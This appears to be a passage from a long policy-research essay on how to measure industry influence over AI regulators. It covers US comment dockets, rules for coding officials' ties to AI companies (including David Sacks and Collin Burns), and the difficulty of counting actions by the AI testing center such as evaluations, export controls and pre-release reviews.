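Agencies can also issue a final rule without proposing it first. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025) reports that six science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of the second Trump administration, 182 of them without notice and comment. A study that compares proposals with final rules would leave out all 182. If insiders skip the comment period more often than outsiders do, the remaining rules will be a poor guide to how insiders run agencies.

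### Who supplies the evidence on AI

Tran and colleagues studied the comments that US agencies receive about AI. They searched the Federal Register and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or other consultation. Some of the dockets are requests for information, in which an agency asks for views without proposing any text. Every docket had led to a government response, such as guidance, a white paper or a report, so the sample leaves out consultations that agencies abandoned.

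The dockets drew 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed comments under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and files that software could not read, leaving 2,664. One of their statistical models lists only 26 dockets for these comments, so some of the 40 dockets apparently contributed none.

Businesses filed 709 of the comments, more than any other group, but backed them with fewer sources than any group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, trade associations and coalitions cited 1.7 times as many, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

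Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through superior information. They treat most businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for a particular policy, and see civil society groups as closer to "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. Their conclusion about capture depends on using citations to measure information. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results gives an agency information it could not get elsewhere, but cites nothing. The study also counts trade associations separately from businesses, though they represent companies too. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so combining the two groups would make industry look better informed.

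Just 38 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own organization. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues did not measure what regulators took up. Many of the consultations have produced no regulation to compare with the comments. Researchers could instead compare the comments with the guidance and reports that agencies issued, either by looking for shared phrases or by checking a list of the commenters' requests. But agencies often publish no draft of these documents, which makes it hard to tell whether a shared phrase was already in the agency's text before the comment arrived.

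## Recording the industry ties of AI officials

Every test described so far needs a list of which officials have ties to which companies. In the regressions for patents and rules, that list supplies T, the variable that marks a tie between an official and a company. Tabakovic and Wollmann could fill in T from the patent office's lists of licensed practitioners. No such lists exist for AI officials, so researchers have to piece T together from documents written for other purposes, and each decision about what counts as a tie can change the result.

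### Where the records come from

The list should start from government posts, because a list that starts from people with known industry ties will contain no outsiders to compare them with. In the United States, the Plum Book, a government directory of political appointments, covers many senior posts, and press releases cover others. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April 2024, lists seven leaders of what is now CAISI and gives short biographies of the five new ones.

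Such lists miss people who run an agency informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center around April 2026. One was Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and a former managing director of Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers. A list of only the center's own leaders would omit him. The same report said three senior officials would move from the center to the White House, but nobody disclosed their names, so researchers cannot look up their careers.

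Senior US officials file a public financial disclosure form, the 278e, listing their assets, sources of income and outside positions. They give the value of each asset as a range, such as $5 million to $25 million. If a lenient decision would raise a share price by 2 percent, an official with a holding in that range would gain between $100,000 and $500,000. Many less senior staff file a confidential form instead, so outsiders cannot see the holdings of the people who choose which models to test and how thoroughly to test them.

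Ethics agreements record what an official promises to do about a conflict of interest, such as selling an asset or recusing themselves from matters that affect a former employer or a holding. Under the usual US rule, an official stays out for one year of matters in which a recent employer is a party. The rule covers a test of that employer's model but not a general policy on how the government tests models, so a new official can help write that policy from the first day.

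US criminal law generally bars officials from taking part in matters in which they have a financial interest, but the person who appointed them can waive the bar by finding the interest too small to affect their integrity. A waiver is useful evidence that a tie existed, because government lawyers thought the official needed one, but it isn't evidence that the official did anyone a favor.

Company websites, LinkedIn and official biographies fill in past jobs, but the people who write them choose what to include. The Commerce Department's biography of Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, mentions that he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. It omits that, until he joined the government, he was a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors of Anthropic. Anthropic's announcements record that role, but a researcher who relied on the official biography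 would miss his tie to the company.

Each tie needs its own row in the dataset, with the official, the company, the kind of tie, its start and end dates, and the document that proves it. Researchers should also record when the document became public. A study of share prices needs that date because investors cannot react to a tie they don't know about.

### Five ways to code David Sacks

David Sacks, co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, was President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He is the best documented insider in US AI policy, but which of his industry ties get recorded still depends heavily on the coding rule.

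| Rule for counting a tie | Result for Sacks |
|---|---|
| He worked for a company that develops leading AI models | No tie |
| He held shares in such a company | Tied to xAI and Meta until he sold |
| His firm invested in a company with AI business | Tied to about 449 companies |
| He served at least six months | Counts by the calendar, uncertain by days worked |
| He had a tie to a company's rival | Almost every large developer qualifies |

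The first rule does not cover Sacks, who made his career at PayPal and in venture capital. The second captures the holdings most likely to matter, but the sale dates are unclear. A White House memo posted online on June 13, 2025, almost five months after he started work, described Sacks as selling his interests in companies such as xAI and Meta (Axios, 2025). According to *NYT piece on SF tech mogul provokes wave of anger*, the New York Times found that his public filings did not make fully clear what he had sold. A careful study would run its analysis twice, using the earliest possible sale date and then the latest.

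Under the third rule, the number of ties depends on how a researcher identifies an AI company. The New York Times counted 708 technology investments held by Sacks and his firm, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to Gizmodo. The Times also found 438 AI-related companies that the filings had classed as software or hardware. If all 438 are among the 449, a researcher who trusted the labels would have found only 11 AI companies. The broader count can overstate ties, because it gives a small stake in an obscure start-up the same weight as a large stake in a company that could succeed or fail because of federal policy.

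Dollar values would fix this, but the government did not publish them. A March 2025 memo on Sacks's cryptocurrency holdings put his shares in two companies, BitGo and Lightning Labs, at about 2.5 and 1.1 percent of his total assets, according to Fortune (2025). A 2.5 percent holding is worth $5 million if total assets are $200 million, and $25 million if they are $1 billion. The percentage may help a lawyer judge whether an interest is big enough to influence a wealthy official, but a researcher estimating what he stood to gain from a decision needs the dollar figure. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee objected in a letter that the public could not check the memo's claims because Sacks's 278e form was not available. When Trump appointed him, Fortune had reported that the post would not require Sacks to disclose his assets publicly or to sell them.

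The fourth rule is hard to apply to Sacks because of his unusual status. He was a special government employee, who may work at most 130 days in any 365 and may keep an outside job. He remained a general partner at Craft Ventures throughout, according to Senator Warren's office (2025). Six months of ordinary working weeks also comes to about 130 days. A six-month service requirement, like the one Duchin and Wang used for acting agency heads, would therefore include Sacks if measured by the calendar, since he held the post for 14 months, but might exclude him if measured by days worked. Nobody outside the White House knows how many days he worked. Warren and seven other members of Congress calculated in September 2025 that he would have used up his 130 days by July 25 if he had worked every business day. Craft Ventures said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under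 the limit.

The fifth rule is to record whether an official might harm a company's competitors. Suppose T is 1 for xAI and 0 for every other developer, and a second variable, U, is 1 for xAI's rivals and 0 for other companies. If all the other developers compete with xAI, then U = 1 − T, and a researcher cannot use a regression to distinguish helping xAI from hurting its rivals. The researcher also needs data on companies that the official affects but that don't compete with xAI, such as chipmakers.

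The waivers were broad. The one on cryptocurrency, dated March 5, 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever, meaning rules and policies rather than decisions about a single company. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of holdings at a substantial personal cost, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Both could be right about the facts, since selling the stakes in the largest developers removes the most obvious motive, but a portfolio of several hundred smaller companies can still gain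 from light regulation of the whole industry.

Sacks also remained influential after leaving the post. In March 2026 he said his time as a special government employee had ended, Reuters reported, and he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council includes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to The Daily Signal. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) counts 12 of its 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. A dataset that weighted each person equally would give these 12 advisers together 12 times the weight of a single official who can order or cancel a test, even though the council only makes recommendations.

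### The officials of 2024 to 2026

The testing center has had several leaders in under three years. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, had been an economic adviser in the Biden White House and had earlier worked at Capital One, a bank. Christiano joined two months after her. He had left OpenAI in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Its work on testing models later became METR, an independent evaluation group. Chris Fall, who took over in late April 2026, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV. He resigned after about three months, and in October the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, hired him as a vice president (CSIS, 2026). Arvind Raman, the head of the testing center's parent agency,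 became acting director, and the testing center still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Power over AI policy had by then shifted towards a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026. It has no budget or legal authority of its own and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it as the new AI czar, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who directs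 the government's personnel office.

None of the four came from a company that builds leading AI models. Clayton was a partner at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, and later chaired Apollo Global Management, an investment company that helps finance data centers. Ferguson had been a Senate lawyer and solicitor general of Virginia. Michael was a senior executive at Uber until 2017. Kupor spent more than a decade as a manager at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose investments include OpenAI and xAI.

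The table codes ten of these people under two rules. The narrow rule counts only past jobs at companies that build AI models. The broad rule also counts investments, board-like roles and ties to suppliers.

| Official | Narrow rule | Broad rule at the time of appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Elizabeth Kelly | None | None reported |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI |
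| Chris Fall | None | None reported |
| David Sacks | None | xAI, Meta, Craft Ventures' portfolio |
| Michael Kratsios | None | Scale AI |
| Jay Clayton | None | Apollo's data center business |
| Andrew Ferguson | None | None reported |
| Emil Michael | None | Depends on his shareholdings |
| Scott Kupor | None | Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio |

Two of the ten are insiders under the narrow rule and at least six under the broad one. If a researcher also requires that the job ended within the previous two years, as Luechinger and Moser did for the Pentagon, Christiano no longer counts because he left OpenAI too early, and only Burns remains. An effect that appears under one rule and vanishes under another would therefore be weak evidence about insiders, so researchers should choose their rule before looking at the outcomes and also publish the results under the other rules.

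An official's industry ties can also change without the official doing anything. In June 2025, Meta was finalizing a deal to pay around $15 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, Kratsios's former employer, according to Axios. His past job had tied him to a supplier whose customers included Google and OpenAI, and after the deal it tied him to a company that one of their rivals nearly half owned. A dataset that recorded his career only once, in January 2025, would miss this change.

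Past employment also does not reliably predict how these officials treat AI companies. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and Michael threatened to use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. One would expect this from two officials without ties to those companies, but also from a government that favors some companies over others regardless of who holds the posts.

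### Collin Burns and the tie that cost a job

Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic when the Commerce Department chose him to lead the testing center in April 2026. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The company had refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The National Security Agency, however, was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organizations because of its hacking abilities.

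Burns lasted a few days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on April 23 that the department had picked Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to go in a different direction. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, gave a different account in an August letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job and that "many believe" the reason was hostility to Burns's former employer. The Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, wrote that the center's director "was hired and then fired within days".

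The accounts agree that the government chose Burns and then dropped him, but they differ on whether he had started the job. The administration has not publicly confirmed its motive. The timing makes the Anthropic tie the most likely reason, but a few days of news reports are not enough to rule out others. Khanna asked for the justification by September 1.

Most studies of insiders assume that a tie helps the connected firm or does nothing. If Burns was removed because of his tie to Anthropic, the tie hurt both him and the company, which lost a former employee in a powerful position. Former officials similarly became a burden to Chinese companies during the anticorruption campaign. Burns also had a tie to OpenAI, which was not in open conflict with the administration, but that tie did not prevent his removal. A dataset with a single column for "industry insider" would not distinguish between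 his two ties.

His removal also distorts the sample of people who stay in office. Suppose that ten candidates have ties to a company in favor, and each tie improves that company's treatment by 4 points on some scale. Ten others have ties to a company out of favor, and each tie worsens its treatment by 4 points. Across all 20, the average effect of a tie is zero. If the government drops eight of the second group before they make any decisions, 12 officials remain, and the average effect among them is

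(10 × 4 − 2 × 4) / 12 = 2.7 points.

A researcher who studied only serving officials would conclude that ties help companies. Limiting the data to officials who served at least six months would worsen this bias, because it would exclude people the government removed for their ties. Recording everyone the government selected, including those who withdrew or lost the job, would correct it. Luechinger and Moser did this with failed Pentagon nominations.

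Researchers can also let the effect of a tie depend on how the government regards the company. Let Y be the leniency of a decision and let H be 1 when the government is in open conflict with the company and 0 when it is not. Then

Y = α × H + β × T + γ × (H × T) + e.

The effect of a tie is β for a company in good standing and β + γ for one in conflict with the government. The α term is needed because an administration at odds with Anthropic may treat it harshly whoever runs the testing center, and a regression without it would attribute that harshness to the former employee. The researcher has to code H from events, such as Hegseth's declaration, that precede the appointment and are separate from the decisions in Y. If a harsh decision counted toward Y and was also the reason for setting H to 1, the result would be circular.

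The Burns case shows that γ may be large and negative, but one man who held the job for at most four days is not enough data to estimate it. The case's effect on other insiders may last longer. Officials who saw what happened to Burns have a reason to avoid helping a former employer that is out of favor, or to be visibly strict with it. Employees of AI companies have a reason not to apply for government jobs.

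### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute relies openly on people from the companies whose models it tests. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, was an investor in AI start-ups. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. By contrast, the first head of the EU AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, was a longtime European Commission official.

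British civil servants must declare business interests that they could further through their official position, and senior ones need approval for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. EU institutions must check candidates for conflicts of interest before hiring them. Former EU officials must report new jobs for two years, and senior ones generally may not lobby their old colleagues for the first 12 months. The EU's AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office to be independent of any company that provides AI systems.

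Neither system publishes the shareholdings of technical staff. Coding rules based on equity work at least partly for US political appointees, but they would leave the column blank for most people at either body. Researchers should record these holdings as missing rather than as "no tie", because otherwise countries that disclose less will appear to have fewer insiders.

Comparing the two bodies' leaders would also reveal little about insiders, because any difference in how the bodies treat companies could come from their different legal powers.

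### From government to AI companies

Kelly, the center's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterward. She had no recorded tie to an AI developer when she became director. A researcher who looked up her career in 2026 could easily code her as tied to Anthropic for her whole time as director, and then see the company's influence in decisions she made long before it hired her. The later job belongs in a separate column, because it would have affected her decisions only if she hoped for it at the time, and there is no evidence that she did.

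Other Biden officials made similar moves. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, also went to Anthropic. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, written for the Revolving Door Project, Dardari (2026) sees such hiring as a way for the industry to win lax regulation and lucrative contracts. But Biden's officials may have had little access to the administration that replaced them, and hiring them could even hurt a company on bad terms with Trump. Their knowledge of how government works is a more plausible benefit while the other party is in power.

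In Britain, higher-ranking officials moved to industry. Rishi Sunak, who set up the UK institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. George Osborne, a former finance minister, joined OpenAI later that year, nine years after leaving the Treasury. A dataset that counted only jobs taken within two years of leaving office would include Sunak but not Osborne.

### The case for hiring insiders

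When the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment, Raimondo justified it by saying the center needed "the top talent our nation has to offer". Few people can test the most advanced models well. Christiano did pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. His job at the center was to design and run tests for abilities that threaten national security. People who have never worked for a developer can learn a great deal from public models, but they have had no chance to see how an unreleased model behaves during training or which tests its makers tried and abandoned.

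Governments that don't hire people from the AI industry may instead turn to those people's employers for advice. Dickinson notes that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance seek expertise from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. A researcher who advises officials informally while working at an AI company still has a salary and shares that depend on the company. If the same researcher takes a government job, they have to give up the salary and can be made to sell the shares, and their industry tie is on record for others to examine. In these respects, insiders are easier to oversee than informal advisers.

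The center's budget also limits its options. The Associated Press put that budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. An agency that small cannot train many specialists from scratch, and strict recusal rules would quickly leave it short of staff. If the center divided its work equally among five developers, an official with ties to two of them would have to stay out of 40 percent of the work.

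The strongest evidence for caution comes from the SEC, where reviewers were more likely to miss errors in accounts that their old firms had audited. An AI agency could reduce the same risk by having a second team without ties to the developer repeat a sample of each insider's tests. Researchers could then compare the two teams' results on the same model, a comparison they usually lack.

By these standards, few of the center's new leaders in 2024 were insiders. Of the five named in the Commerce Department's release, only Christiano had worked for a company that builds AI models. The others came from government and universities, though Mark Latonero had also advised the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded. Coders would also have to decide whether that counts as a tie.

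### Influence without an appointment

A list of ties leaves out much of what worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024. The table shows the six channels of influence that came up most often in the 17 interviews.

| Channel | Interviews | Would a list of ties reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems government works on | 15 | Only where an insider does the steering |
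| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 | No, though lobbying registers show some of it |
| Influence over academic research | 10 | Only if the list includes research funding |
| Control of the information that government receives | 9 | No |
| Status, or officials' deference to people they admire | 7 | Rarely |
| Influence over the media | 7 | No |

Sacks, the Burns affair and the Super Intelligence Force have since made appointments a much more visible channel, and the same experts might now rank them higher. The other channels remain, however. In 2026, Amazon took concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Axios also reported that Ryan Baasch, an aide at the National Economic Council, was carrying on the work of Sacks and of Sriram Krishnan, another adviser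 from Silicon Valley. An insider's influence can therefore continue after they leave, through colleagues who have no industry ties themselves.

Industry may also influence policy through several channels at once. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for an executive order against state AI laws, according to Michigan Public, while Sacks was pressing for it inside the White House. Trump signed it in December 2025. A study that recorded only Sacks's ties would attribute the whole result to him, including any effect of the companies' lobbying. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to add lobbying spending and recorded meetings to the dataset, and compare policies the companies lobbied for when an insider was in government with those they lobbied for when none was.

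## What AI agencies do that can be counted

Researchers need a list of officials' industry ties and a record of what those officials did, including the date and company for each action. AI agencies make few such records public. The table lists the main federal actions in the United States up to early December 2026.

| Action | How many the public knows of | Who holds the record | Are the company and date public? | What a rise would mean |
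|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with developers | 5 developers | The testing center | Yes, with a summary of the terms | More access to models, unless the terms got weaker |
| Evaluations completed | More than 40 by May 2026 | The testing center | Rarely | More tests, of unknown depth |
| Published assessments of Chinese models | At least 6 since September 2025 | The testing center | Yes | More openness, but only about foreign rivals |
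| Reviews before release under the June 2026 order | Undisclosed | The White House and the National Security Agency | No | Stricter, if a review can delay a release |
| Export controls on an American developer's models | 1, covering 2 models | The Commerce Department | Yes | Stricter |
| Supply chain risk declarations against a developer | 1 | The Pentagon | Yes | Depends on the reason |
| FTC subpoenas to developers | 2 companies | The FTC | Names, but little of the contents | Stricter, if anything follows |
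| Defense contracts with developers | 4 in 2025, worth up to $200 million each | The Pentagon | Yes | Neither stricter nor looser |

Like undisclosed shareholdings, an undisclosed count belongs in a dataset as missing, not as zero.

### Agreements and evaluations

Companies take part in the testing center's work voluntarily, so its agreements limit what it can examine. The center signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, under its original name, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives. The new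 terms could have widened or narrowed its access without changing the number of agreements.

Later that month, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Transformer reported. A researcher who counted agreements from the website in April, May and June could record a rise and then a fall, although the developers may have kept sharing their models throughout.

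The number of evaluations is also hard to interpret. NIST said in May that the center had completed more than 40 under its agreements, some of them on models that developers had not released. It did not say what counts as one evaluation, so 40 could mean 40 models, or 10 models each tested for four dangers. Almost none of the results are public. NIST's list of the center's updates includes a joint test of a model before release, which the center, then under its old name, ran with its British counterpart. The other model assessments on the list are all of Chinese models.

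Some of the center's work is not oversight. Its mission statement, on the NIST page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but also guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A count of everything the center does would therefore combine its work for American companies with its oversight of them.

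### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The center was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

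The center kept publishing reports after the order, although obeying it to the letter would have meant publishing none. It posted assessments of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 17 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on July 23. It later published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, guidance on handling incidents, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November, in the article carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center had published three assessments of Chinese models in the nine months before the order and then published two within a week in July, so a researcher who counted reports per month would conclude that the order to publish less had made the center more open.

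Most likely, either the pause covered only American models or officials soon relaxed it for foreign ones. The public knows of the order only through press reports, so its exact scope is uncertain. The public has clearly lost a regular account of how American developers' models perform, which a study of those developers' former employees would need.

The center still publishes a few results for American models, because it uses those models as a benchmark for Chinese ones. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes the center's own scores for Anthropic and OpenAI models on nine tests of ability, and compares how readily some of those models answer sensitive questions about biology. A researcher could collect these figures, but the center chose the American models for comparison, so they are not a fair sample of what it tests.

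More reports about Chinese models can also benefit American industry. When the center criticized the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". Stigler's list of favors that an industry wants from the state includes measures against substitute products, and a government report that warns customers off a rival is close to such a measure. The reports are less one-sided than Lutnick's remark. The center found GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than other models whose weights anyone can download, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) rated that model cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

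### Review before release

The executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 asks agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed for 90 days. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

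The director of the National Security Agency decides which AI models the early-access framework covers, after consulting other officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The tests behind that decision are classified, so outsiders cannot find out how many models qualified or how many of those the government reviewed, and cannot calculate the share reviewed. Early access might otherwise have been the best single measure of AI oversight in the United States, since each review would have a company, a model, a start date and an end date.

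The framework itself is also secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its August deadline for finishing the framework but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished in September, when *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) appeared. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had read it, while developers of open models were largely left out. Officials can help some companies and not others by showing them the rules early, and a count of reviews would not include this benefit.

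In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check whether they do, so the pact has produced no record researchers can use.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The export controls are the best documented action against a developer, but even they are hard to score. The government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026 (Tech Times, *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test*, 2026). The Commerce Department acted out of concern about the models' hacking abilities and lifted the controls after about two weeks (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

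A count of new restrictions would show one for June, while a count of restrictions in force at the end of the year would show none. The number of days in force, about 14, is a better measure than either, but why the restriction was lifted matters more than when. Anthropic said that the center's researchers had tested its earlier and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the company improved its safeguards to get the controls lifted, the episode made the models safer and the lifting was not a concession. But Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic and reopen access, which suggests that influence played a part. The center's own findings would help settle this, but the public has only Anthropic's account of them.

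Tech Times argued that the controls had failed because GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had matched or come close to leading American models at this kind of hacking. The center's later results show a wider gap. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's earlier model, scored 57.2 percent. The controls therefore probably covered abilities that GLM-5.2 lacked.

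Export controls are also a narrow measure. Transformer reported that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A study that counted only export controls would record strict treatment of Anthropic but no restrictions on OpenAI, even though the government held up both companies' models.

### Subpoenas, statutes and contracts

The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. A subpoena demands documents or testimony and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public tends to learn of one only when the agency or the company discloses it, and the FTC may close one without any public record. A researcher can record that an investigation exists with only the companies' names and a rough date, but would need to know its subject to count it as stricter safety oversight, because the FTC's power over deceptive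 practices covers privacy and advertising as well as dangerous behavior by AI models.

Three newer laws set duties for developers of advanced models, and each creates a different kind of record. The table describes the laws as enacted.

| Law | Enforceable from | Largest penalty | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A list of the models that pose systemic risk, and formal decisions |
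| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | Developers' safety frameworks, lawsuits, and anonymous yearly summaries of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Developers' safety frameworks and lawsuits |

New York's law cannot be enforced in 2026, and the EU's rules had been enforceable for only four months by early December. The EU AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a company to restrict its model or take it off the market. Its list of models with systemic risk would give researchers a denominator they lack in the United States. Formal decisions are a poor measure of what happens early in a case, though, because a company that changes its model after a private letter may never face one.

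California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the office's yearly summaries will omit company names, so researchers won't be able to tell whether a connected firm reported more incidents than its rivals. Even if the names were public, reports could rise because models had become more dangerous or because companies had become more honest.

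Defense contracts are well documented, but the records reveal little about oversight. In 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though it may never spend the full $800 million. The terms of use matter more for safety than these amounts. The Pentagon later declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to punish it for keeping its own limits on use, so a list of penalties could wrongly count that declaration as tough oversight. Researchers should therefore record what each action pushed the company to do, because the harshness of an action doesn't show whether it improved safety.

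### The official on paper

Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press for a November 2026 article that staff at the testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and money. The center still formally belonged to the Commerce Department, and Arvind Raman was its acting director.

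An informal arrangement of this kind seems to have begun much earlier. According to Reuters, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run the center around April. The three officials due to move from the center to the White House would report to them. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to Gizmodo, Cairncross was also among the officials who told the center in June to stop publishing, so a researcher who attributed that decision to Chris Fall, the center's director at the time, would be studying the wrong person's career.

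According to Transformer, Politico listed seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Anthropic's Mythos. Two worked at the Commerce Department, and none worked at the testing center.

This mistake usually makes an insider's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose that a tie raises the share of a company's requests that an official grants by β points. If the named official decides only a share s of the requests, and the ties of whoever decides the rest are unrelated to the named official's, a study will find an average effect of

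s × β.

If industry ties change decisions by 10 points but the named official makes only 40 percent of the decisions, the estimate is 4 points. A small estimate could therefore mean that ties have little effect or that the named official has little influence. If the real decision-makers have ties to a rival company, the estimate can have the wrong sign.

Because it can be unclear who was in charge of a decision, researchers can record several names for each one: the official who signed it, the one who ran the technical work, and anyone who reportedly gave instructions. They should also record the source for each name, since an anonymous account in the press is weaker evidence than a signature. If the result holds whichever name they use, the uncertainty matters less.

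### Why volume is a poor measure

An agency can double its output and make nobody safer. Let N be the number of models it tests, S the number of serious flaws in each, d the share of flaws that it finds, and a the share of those that developers then fix. The number of flaws fixed is

N × S × d × a.

Suppose every model has 10 serious flaws. One agency briefly evaluates 20 models, finds 10 percent of the flaws and persuades developers to fix half of those, for a total of 20 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 fixes. Another evaluates only 5 models, finds 60 percent of the flaws and persuades developers to fix 80 percent of those, for a total of 5 × 10 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24 fixes. The first agency would report four times as many evaluations but secure less than half as many fixes. An insider who wanted to look busy while sparing the industry could increase the number of evaluations and let the share of flaws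 found fall.

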